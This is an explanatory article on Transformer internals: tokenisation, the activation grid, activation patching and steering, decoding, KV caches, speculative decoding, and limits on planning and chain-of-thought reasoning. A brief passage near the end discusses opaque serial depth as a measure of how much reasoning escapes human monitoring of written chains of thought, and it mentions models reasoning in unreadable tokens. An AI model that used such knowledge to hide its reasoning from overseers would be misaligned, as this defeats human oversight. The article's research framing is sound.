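# How Transformer language models generate text and form internal activations, and why those activations can be read and edited

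## What does a language model consist of?

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Most large language models in use today are Transformers, a family of neural networks that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for machine translation. A Transformer turns text into lists of numbers, passes these lists through a long series of arithmetic steps, and turns the last list into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. To produce a sentence, the surrounding software picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

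A model's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can look at them. Researchers record activations and try to work out what they represent. They also overwrite activations during the computation and watch how the output changes. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

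A Transformer has few parts, and the question "What is the capital of Massachusetts?" passes through all of them. The model used here is Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download. The "8B" means the model has roughly 8 billion adjustable numbers.

### From text to vectors

The first step is to split the text into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and the model has a fixed list of them, called its vocabulary. *Transformer Teardown* (2024) traces a single prompt through Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt is a question that splits into seven tokens: "What", " is", " the", " capital", " of", " Massachusetts" and "?". Each space belongs to the token after it. Every token has a number, which is its place in the vocabulary. For example, " capital" is 6864 and "?" is 30.

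Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, work through a small example. In the string abcababc, the most common pair is ab. Replacing it with d shortens the string from eight symbols to five, dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e leaves ede. On real text, the merging continues for many thousands of rounds, after which common words are single tokens and rare ones are still split into several. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters on a sample of English, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

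The model next looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The token's row is called its embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, each row holds 4,096 numbers, which are set during training. The lookup doesn't depend on context, so " capital" gets the same row whether the text is about cities or money. It doesn't depend on word order either; Llama accounts for that later, inside the attention heads.

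### Vectors, dot products and directions

An embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow. For example, the arrow for (5, 5) ends five steps to the right and five steps up from where it starts. Adding two vectors means adding their matching entries.

The dot product of two vectors is the number you get by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For example, the dot product of (5, 5) and (0.6, 0.8) is 3 + 4 = 7. It is positive when the vectors point in roughly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces it as a similarity score for this reason, although it also grows with the lengths of the vectors.

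A direction is the way an arrow points, whatever its length. The vector (0.6, 0.8) is exactly one unit long, so we can use it to represent its direction, and its dot product with (5, 5), the 7 above, is how far (5, 5) extends in that direction. Adding two units of this direction to (5, 5) gives (6.2, 6.6), whose dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 9, an increase of exactly two. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the first, and the vector's dot product with it is 1 both before and after the addition. So we can move a vector along one direction without changing how far it extends along a perpendicular one.

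The same arithmetic holds for 4,096 numbers, though nobody can draw the arrows. Language model researchers usually use "direction" more specifically, to mean a line along which they think one property varies, such as whether the text is in French. They have to test whether a model stores a given property this way.

### Layers, and scores for the next token

The seven embeddings enter a stack of 32 layers. Each layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, which many papers call an FFN, for feed-forward network). The attention block contains attention heads, units that copy transformed information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP works on each position separately and contains the neurons. Both blocks add their output to the vector they received, so each position has a single vector that every block updates. Elhage and colleagues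 call this vector the residual stream. Others call it the embedding at every layer, but Elhage and colleagues avoid that term, partly because they believe the vector comes to hold a lot of information about other tokens.

After the last layer comes the unembedding matrix, which has one column of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the final vector at the last position, here the position of the question mark, and takes its dot product with each column. The results are the logits, one score per token. In a made-up model with two-number vectors, the last vector might be (2, 1), the column for "Boston" (3, 1) and the column for "Paris" (1, −1). "Boston" then scores 7 and "Paris" scores 1. A further formula turns the scores into probabilities. The real model does this for about 128,000 columns at once. (The prompt in *Transformer Teardown* also contains an instruction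 to answer in one word, so that the top token should be "Boston" and not the start of a full sentence.)

Without the layers, a model would look up a token's embedding and send it straight to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues consider this model, which can only learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". After our question, it would use only the question mark to compute its scores, so it would give the same scores after a question about Texas. The word " Massachusetts" is one position earlier. For it to affect the scores, information has to move from that position to the last one, and in a Transformer only the attention heads move information between positions.

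### Weights and activations

A model's weights are the numbers in its embedding matrix, its unembedding matrix and all the matrices inside its layers. Training sets the weights, and they then stay the same for every input. A configuration file for a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a vocabulary of 128,256 entries and marks the embedding and unembedding as separate matrices. Each therefore holds about 525 million weights, and together they make up over an eighth of the model.

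Training adjusts the weights so that, at each position in the training text, the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Meta first trained the Llama 3 models this way on about 15 trillion tokens, then trained them further to follow instructions and suit human preferences.

Activations are the values the model computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change with the text. A forward pass is one run of this computation, from input tokens to next-token scores. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the word "bank" in a sentence about a walk by a pond. The model looks up the same embedding, a row of weights, for "bank" here as it would in a sentence about loans. In later layers the two vectors differ, because the attention heads have brought in information from "pond" in one sentence and from words about money in the other. A researcher can study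 weights without any text, but activations exist only when the model processes a text, so any claim about them depends on which texts the researcher ran.

### The grid of activations

We can picture the residual-stream vectors as a grid with one column per token. The bottom row holds the embeddings, the next row holds the vectors after layer 1, and so on up to layer 32. For the seven tokens of the question, the grid has 33 rows and 7 columns, or 231 cells, each containing a vector of 4,096 numbers. In their course notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) treat each row as one matrix and call it the activations for that layer.

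Information in the grid flows upwards and to the right, because each cell depends only on cells in lower rows of its own column and earlier columns. Jurafsky and Martin compare two sentences about a chicken that did not cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. Yet the column above "it" is the same in both sentences, in every row, because the word that differs comes later. If the model works out what "it" refers to, the result can only appear in the columns from "tired" or "wide" onwards, not in the column above "it".

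Papers use the phrase "a layer's activations" loosely for at least three things: the residual-stream vector after the layer, as in the grid; the output of an attention head, which is the vector that one head adds at one position; and the values of the neurons inside the MLP, one number per neuron. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a separate symbol for each. Separate symbols are useful because the vectors differ in length and meaning, so a direction found among the neuron values is not a direction in the residual stream.

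"Hidden state" usually means the residual-stream vector. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, defines the hidden states as the output of the embedding step plus the output of each layer, so a model with 32 layers has 33 levels of hidden states. "Representation" is a vaguer term. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses it interchangeably with "activation". The primer uses "neuron" only for the values inside the MLP, and calls a single entry of any other vector a "unit" or "dimension". In older papers, "neuron" may mean any entry of any vector.

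### The size of one model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the 8B model as having 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 neurons. That makes 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons in total. The paper gives the model's width (the length of the residual-stream vector) as 4,096 and its vocabulary as 128,000 tokens. The exact vocabulary figure in the configuration file is 128,256, which includes special markers, such as the one for the beginning of a text, numbered from 128,000 upwards.

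For a prompt of 100 tokens, which is about 400 characters of English, a forward pass computes the following vectors.

| Kind of activation | Numbers in each vector | Vectors for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream vector, at the embedding and after each layer | 4,096 | 3,300 |
| Output of one attention head | 4,096 | 102,400 |
| Neuron values in one layer | 14,336 | 3,200 |

The grid's 3,300 vectors contain about 13.5 million numbers, and the neurons add about 46 million. Each head first computes only 128 numbers, which a matrix then expands to the full width, so the head outputs contain less information than the table suggests, though they look like the largest group. Recording them before the expansion takes only 128 numbers per head. This is a small model; Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so its grid for the same prompt would contain about fifteen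 times as many numbers.

### Changing an activation

All these numbers sit in ordinary computer memory while the model runs. A researcher can therefore pause the forward pass at any point, change some of them, and let the remaining layers continue from the changed values. Three such changes come up again and again:

- Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts.
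- Patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in a run on a different text.
- Adding a vector means choosing a direction, multiplying it by a number that sets the strength, and adding the result to an activation, usually in the residual stream.

None of the three operations changes the weights, so the next run starts from the original model. To measure the effect, the researcher picks an output, such as the logit of "Boston", and subtracts its value in the normal run from its value in the changed run. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes patching in these terms, as a way to find the components that affect a prediction directly or indirectly. Researchers can also use the same operations to control a model. Zhang and colleagues point out that zeroing a group of neurons is mechanically the same whether the purpose is to learn what they do or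 to stop the model from writing in Chinese.

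## How does the model produce text one token at a time?

A forward pass scores candidates for only the next token, so the software has to run the model in a loop to write a reply of hundreds of tokens.

### The probability of a whole text

The loop relies on the chain rule of probability. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end:

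P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Boston" after the question about Massachusetts, 0.8 to a full stop after "Boston", and 0.95 to the marker that ends the reply after the full stop. The reply "Boston." then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684.

The chain rule holds for every probability distribution over texts, so a model that only predicts the next token still assigns a probability to every possible text. The chain rule doesn't settle whether working in this order limits what a model can reason out. Language models use the same weights at every position, so the same network has to accept texts of any length. Each position could in principle have its own weights, but Baptista and colleagues explain that these would take too much data to train and too much memory to store.

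### From scores to a chosen token

The loop has five steps:

1. Run the model on all the tokens so far.
2. Take the logits at the last position.
3. Convert them into probabilities.
4. Choose a token.
5. Append it to the text and return to step 1, unless it is an end marker or the text has reached its maximum length.

The formula for step 3 is the softmax. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

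The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is one higher than another's is always about 2.718 times as probable. So if an edit to an activation raises the logit of "Boston" and every other logit by the same amount, it doesn't change what the model writes.

The user can also set a temperature, a positive number that divides every logit before the softmax. A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits, which concentrates probability on the top token.

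| Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

In step 4, greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. At temperature 1 in the example, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.665 selects the first token, one from 0.665 to 0.910 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many systems also drop unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a set total, such as 0.9. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias,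 2022) treats all of these methods as plain sampling from an adjusted set of probabilities, with greedy decoding giving one token all the probability.

Temperature and sampling are applied after the forward pass has finished, so they don't change the activations that produced the current scores. They affect later activations only through the selected token.

Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily find the most probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the best continuation after A has probability 0.5 and the best one after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A, so its text has a probability of at most 0.30, while the best text starting with B has 0.36. Checking every possible text is impractical, since Llama 3.1's vocabulary allows about 10⁵¹ different ten-token replies. Beam search is a compromise that keeps a small number of the most probable partial texts at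 each step and extends each of them.

Greedy decoding can also make a model repeat itself endlessly. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) used problems from a high-school mathematics contest to test open models that write out long chains of reasoning. With greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck in loops in 30% of its responses, while its larger teacher model hardly ever did. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, but the responses stayed much longer than the teacher's, so the added randomness did not make the small model as good as its teacher at choosing the next step. Companies that release reasoning models usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

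### The causal mask

The causal mask prevents information in the grid of activations from flowing to the left. An attention head at one position computes a score for every position, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that determine how much the head copies from each. The mask replaces the scores of all later positions with minus infinity, so their weights are exactly zero. For the seven tokens of the Massachusetts question, this leaves 28 of the 49 pairs of positions, because each token can copy only from itself and the tokens before it.

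The mask lets training use every position of a text at once. In one forward pass over the question, the model predicts " is" from the column above "What", " the" from the column above " is", and so on. Without the mask, a head could copy the next token from the column to its right, and the model would learn nothing about predicting it. Preventing this without a mask would take a separate run for every prefix, or thousands of runs for a text of a few thousand tokens.

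At each position, the training program computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.665 gives a loss of 0.41, and a probability of 0.090 gives a loss of 2.41. The program adds up the losses over all positions and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum. By the chain rule of probability, this sum is also minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole text. During this training, the model always predicts the next token from the real earlier tokens, but during generation it has to continue from what it has already written, including any mistakes.

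The mask also reduces the computation needed to generate text. Appending a token adds a column on the right of the grid, and because earlier columns can't depend on it, their activations don't change. The software can store what it needs from them and compute only the new column. For the same reason, researchers can run a finished reply through the model once and get the activations it computed while generating that reply, apart from rounding differences.

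Rounding occasionally changes which token the model produces. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and programs with and without stored activations add in different orders. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that, with 16-bit numbers, the two kinds of program can produce different tokens. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports a similar divergence between number formats, even when no token is chosen at random. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the two runs then continue from different texts.

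### Processing the prompt, then decoding

Generation has two phases. In the first, usually called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in one forward pass. In the second, called decoding, each forward pass processes only the most recently added token. The computation per token is similar in both phases, but each forward pass also requires the chip to fetch the model's weights from memory, which are about 16 billion bytes for Llama 3.1 8B. Prefill fetches them once for the whole prompt, while decoding fetches them again for every token. Leviathan and colleagues note that memory speed often limits large models more than arithmetic speed does.

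During decoding, the attention heads still need information from earlier positions. A head uses two vectors from each earlier position: a key, which helps determine how much to copy from there, and a value, which is what the head copies. The software stores these vectors in the KV cache, which holds one key and one value per key-value head in every layer for each token so far. When a new token arrives, each layer computes the token's keys and values, adds them to the cache, and reads from the whole cache.

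The model needs nothing else from earlier positions, so the cache doesn't contain their residual-stream vectors or neuron values. It also leaves out queries, the vectors that a head compares with the keys, because a head uses each query only at that query's own position. Anyone who wants to study the rest of the grid has to record it during the forward pass or compute it again.

Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) recomputed them from the vector entering each layer and compared the results with the cache in six models. The values matched exactly, and so did the keys, except in some layers of Google's Gemma model, where the recomputation counted positions from a different starting point. An edit to the residual stream at a prompt token therefore changes the keys and values that later layers compute there, and these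 stay in the cache for the rest of the reply. If a researcher makes the edit after the keys and values are cached, the cache keeps the old ones until the program recomputes them.

### How large the cache gets

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the 8B model 8 key-value heads for its 32 attention heads, so four attention heads share each set of keys and values. This arrangement is grouped-query attention, and Meta chose it partly to shrink the cache. According to *RefineKV* (2026), a paper on cache compression, each key or value has 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

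2 × 32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB,

where the 2 at the front counts the key and the value. The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens, and a text of that length needs 16 GiB, about as much as the weights themselves. If every attention head had its own keys and values, it would need 64 GiB. All users of a server can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache.

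Two conversations that start with the same text can share the cache entries for that text, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting those entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, keeps caches on disk for this purpose.

The figures below for cache per token, except Llama's, were calculated by Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of model architectures. All the figures assume 2 bytes per number, although some of these models use fewer in their caches.

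| Model | Growth of the cache per token |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 144 KiB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 KiB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.9 KiB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.6 KiB |
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 24 KiB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.6 KiB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.7 KiB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.1 KiB |

The DeepSeek models are far larger than Llama 3.1 8B, so their smaller caches come from their design. DeepSeek-V3 replaces the separate keys and values in each layer with one compressed vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 numbers that encode the token's position. DeepSeek-V3.2 adds another 128 numbers per layer, which it uses to select which earlier tokens to attend to. This selection saves computation, but the extra numbers make the cache larger. In Qwen3-Next, only 12 of the 48 layers have a growing cache, and the others keep a fixed-size summary.

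DeepSeek-V4 merges the entries of neighbouring tokens into a weighted sum, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. About half of V4-Pro's layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry, and the rest merge every 128. In the layers with groups of 4, a new token reads only the merged entries that score highest for it, while in the layers with groups of 128 it reads them all. Because a merged entry includes information about the last token in its group, the causal mask must hide it from the earlier tokens in that group. Each token can therefore read merged entries only from earlier groups, and the model keeps a short window of recent tokens unmerged so that a token can still read those before it in its own group.

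With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs a cache 10% the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's, and V4-Flash needs one 7% the size. *DeepSeek-V4* also estimates that the models' cache is about 2% the size of the cache in a common design with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, as in Llama 3.1 8B.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the company's next model has a growing cache of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's and a 437th the size of the first DeepSeek model's. All but the first two of the model's 40 layers share four growing caches. The model stores the main entries in these caches at 4 bits per number, whereas V4 used 8 bits for most of them. DeepSeek found that the lower precision made the model only marginally worse.

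V4.1-Flash also runs only the last stretch of the prompt through the upper half of its layers. These 20 layers take their long-range keys and values from the residual stream after layer 20, so the model can fill their cache without running them. As a result, it uses 8 billion of its weights for each prompt token and 16 billion for each token it writes. The upper half of the activation grid is therefore empty for most of the prompt.

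### Speculative decoding

Since fetching the weights takes most of the time in decoding, checking five tokens in one pass takes hardly longer than computing one. Speculative decoding uses this by having a small, fast draft model write a few tokens ahead, then having the large model process all of them in a single forward pass. As in training, the causal mask ensures that this pass gives the right next-token probabilities at every position. The software then decides, from left to right, which draft tokens to keep.

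Leviathan and colleagues found a rule for this decision that leaves the output probabilities exactly as they were. The large model assigns the drafted token a probability p, and the draft model assigns it a probability q. The software keeps the token if q is no greater than p, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens whose p is greater than their q, in proportion to p − q.

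Let the large model have the probabilities from before, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and let the draft model have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Token | Large model (p) | Draft model (q) | Drafted and kept | Drawn as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.665 |
| Second | 0.245 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.245 |
| Third | 0.090 | 0.3 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |

The draft model proposes the third token with probability 0.3, but the target probability is 0.090, so the software keeps it only 30% of the time (0.090/0.3). It therefore rejects the third token in 21% of all draws. The draft model proposes the first two tokens too rarely, by a combined 0.21, and the replacement draw makes up this shortfall by picking one of them after each rejection.

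The same argument works for any two models. A token comes out as a kept draft with probability min(p, q). It comes out as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q), because the chance of a rejection equals the sum of max(0, p − q) over the whole vocabulary. The two probabilities add up to p, as q + (p − q) if p is larger and as p + 0 if q is larger. A bad draft model therefore slows generation but never changes the output probabilities. A group at DeepMind independently published a similar method and proof in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023).

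This proof covers one token, and *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends it to whole texts. By the chain rule, a text's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so if every token has the right probability, the whole text does too. Only the probabilities are guaranteed to match, so two sampled replies can still differ, just as two ordinary samples can. Greedy decoding produces the same text with or without speculative decoding, apart from the rounding effects described earlier.

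The time this saves depends on how often the software keeps a draft token. If that rate is α at every position and there are γ draft tokens, one pass of the large model yields (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α) tokens on average. With a rate of 0.8 and five draft tokens, that is 3.69 tokens per pass. The maximum is six because the large model's pass also supplies the probabilities for one extra token when all the drafts are kept, as *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) explains. This example requires about 1.63 times as much arithmetic, since the work on rejected drafts is wasted. Leviathan and colleagues measured a speedup of two to three times on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights.

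DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a built-in drafting module, DSpark, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues introduced in *DSpark* (2026). The module has just three layers and drafts five tokens at a time. It also estimates how likely the large model is to accept each token. The server uses these estimates and its current load to decide how many of the drafted tokens the large model should check.

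## Does producing one token at a time limit what the model can plan or compute?

A model that writes one token at a time can represent any distribution over texts, by the chain rule of probability. But computing a single next-token probability may take many steps of reasoning, and one forward pass can perform only a fixed number.

### What passes from one step to the next

Each step of generation passes two things to the next: the chosen token and the KV cache. The token enters at the bottom of the grid of activations, as an embedding. It carries little information, since a choice among Llama 3.1's 128,256 tokens amounts to about 17 bits. The cache is far larger, but each layer can read only the keys and values that the same layer computed at earlier positions. Layer 21's keys and values, for example, are computed from the output of layer 20. So if layer 20 computes a result at one position,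 only layers 21 to 32 can use it from the cache at later positions.

Information therefore reaches the top of the grid after at most 32 layers, whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. A longer prompt adds columns that the model computes in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps that each depend on the one before. Only the chosen token carries a result from the top of the grid back to the bottom. If the model writes 100 tokens before its answer, a chain of steps can run through 101 passes, or 3,232 layers. This is why it can help a model to first write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought.

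Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and the prompt lists 1,000 swaps of two cups. A 32-layer model that writes down the ball's position after every swap needs only the last position and the next swap each time. If the model must answer immediately, it has to combine all the swaps within its 32 layers. It could merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then merge pairs of neighbouring rearrangements until one remains, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But every doubling of the list adds a round, so with a fixed number of layers this method fails on a long enough list.

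### How much written steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a Transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. Without any such tokens, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits that have majority-vote gates, a number of layers that stays fixed as the input gets longer, and a size that grows no faster than a power of the input length.

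| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of n tokens | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and possibly more |
| A power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

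A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a few states it is in. The cup problem needs a machine with five states, one for each place the ball can be. In the proof for the bottom rows, the Transformer imitates such a machine, or a full computer, by writing one token for each step.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a problem in modular arithmetic that Transformers can solve with a chain of thought and probably can't solve without one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested Transformers on four arithmetic problems. They solved the three inherently serial ones only with a chain of thought.

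The theorems concern a fixed network and ever longer inputs, so they don't rule out solving any particular short problem. They also assume that the larger classes contain problems outside TC⁰, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still describes as a belief. The positive results need a slightly modified Transformer, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

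Trained models often make poor use of the depth they have. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question about a year. Answering takes two steps. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat random guessing when they had to answer directly. Yet *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, took two steps in a single pass to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". One difference is that Claude could have learned both facts about Texas in training, while the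 birth years appeared only in the prompt.

To measure the depth limit, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps (*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026). Any longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text, where people can monitor it. The measure counts individual operations instead of layers, so in standard models it grows with the logarithm of the text length (*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, 2026). It grows because an attention head has to add up contributions from all earlier positions, and adding n numbers in pairs takes about log n rounds.

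The tokens don't have to be words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes earlier work that inserted meaningless "pause" tokens before the answer. The paper itself trains models to reason in tokens that are not words. By the argument above, a fixed pause token should allow more parallel work but not longer chains of computation, because it adds a column to the grid without carrying a result back to the bottom layer. A token that the model chooses does carry a result back, so it should allow longer chains, even if nobody can read it.

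### Do errors pile up?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularised a different objection, and LeCun (2024) put it on a slide for a talk at Harvard. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that a text of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 1%, the chance that a 500-token text is entirely correct is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A better model only delays the problem. If e falls to 0.01%, the chance rises to 95% for 500 tokens, but it is still only 0.7% for 50,000.

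The algebra is right, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) points out, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. The second assumption matters most. If an on-track text goes wrong with probability e at each token, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability r, the chance of being on track settles at r / (e + r). With e = 1% and r = 5%, that is 83%, however long the text gets. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* likewise argues that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice it and correct it, so the chance of error can fall as the text grows.

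Errors are also unevenly spread across tokens. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite measurements in which only about 5 to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, while the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. If 50 of 500 tokens each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, the text is correct 61% of the time. They also report that different samples tend to contain different mistakes, so a majority vote over several answers removes many of them.

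Reasoning models routinely write 5,000 tokens or more on a hard problem and often get it right. If each token had an independent 1% chance of introducing an unrecoverable error, the chance of a correct answer over 5,000 tokens would be about 10⁻²². A 50% success rate would require an error rate of about 0.014% per token. So these models either make very few serious errors per token or correct many of the ones they make. Their written reasoning does contain a lot of corrections.

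Errors can still accumulate. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this effect in older models and found that mistakes in the generated text led to further mistakes. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which can get stuck in endless loops, is a more recent example of a model that fails to recover. LeCun's formula fits best when a single mistake ruins the result and neither the model nor anything else checks it.

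### Training on correct prefixes

LeCun assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, show that training can fail to achieve this. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, a practice known as teacher forcing. For some tasks, those earlier tokens reveal so much of the answer that the model never learns the hard part.

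The test case is a graph shaped like a star, with a centre and several arms. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the centre and a goal, which is the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from the centre to the goal, so it has to identify the right arm before it writes the first step. Tracing the path backwards from the goal is easy, because only one connection leads to each node.

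In training, the model sees the correct earlier steps when it predicts each new one. After the first step, it can get every token right by following the only connection that leads outwards from the previous node. It quickly learns this shortcut, after which it can learn only from the first step. But to get that step right, the model has to trace the whole arm back from the goal, and training doesn't reward a partly correct method. If the method has l parts, with c candidates for each, the model may have to search through cˡ combinations.

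Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on up to 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with d arms, the models found the right path about one time in d, no better than random guessing. When given a randomly chosen first step, the models followed that arm to its end nearly 100% of the time, whether or not it was the right one. Mamba, a network that doesn't use attention, failed in the same way.

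The same networks learned the task when they had to write the path in reverse. So they had enough depth, and they failed because of the writing order combined with the training method. A chain of thought that first traced the path backwards would presumably help for the same reason, but the training data contained no such examples.

### Do models plan ahead anyway?

Training on next-token prediction can also prepare a model for later tokens. Later positions read from earlier ones, so training adjusts the computation at an early position to reduce losses at later positions too. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways an early position can end up holding information useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something there that only later tokens need. With breadcrumbs, it computes what it needs for the next token,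 and the result is also useful later.

To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, the researchers trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position could not adjust the computation at earlier positions. Myopic models can leave breadcrumbs, but their training does not reward pre-caching. On an artificial task that required pre-caching, ordinary models did well, while myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. On ordinary text, a small GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version given only the current token. Myopic training therefore removed only about 6% of the benefit of context, which suggests that the small model mostly relied on breadcrumbs. In a second family of models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size.

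An earlier experiment looked for future tokens directly in the activations. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a single residual-stream vector from GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, and inserted it into a run on an unrelated prompt. For example, the vector might come from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", where the next two tokens are "New" and "York". They tested whether the model could still produce "York" when given the vector and the token "New". With a prompt trained for the purpose, the model matched the original run's second token more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the preceding token. The test included only cases where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the later tokens easier to predict too.

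Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say a model plans only if it has a representation of a future word that causes it to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. Predicting a future token from an activation therefore doesn't prove that the model has planned it. They give the example of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6, whose future output is easy to predict even though it needs no plan.

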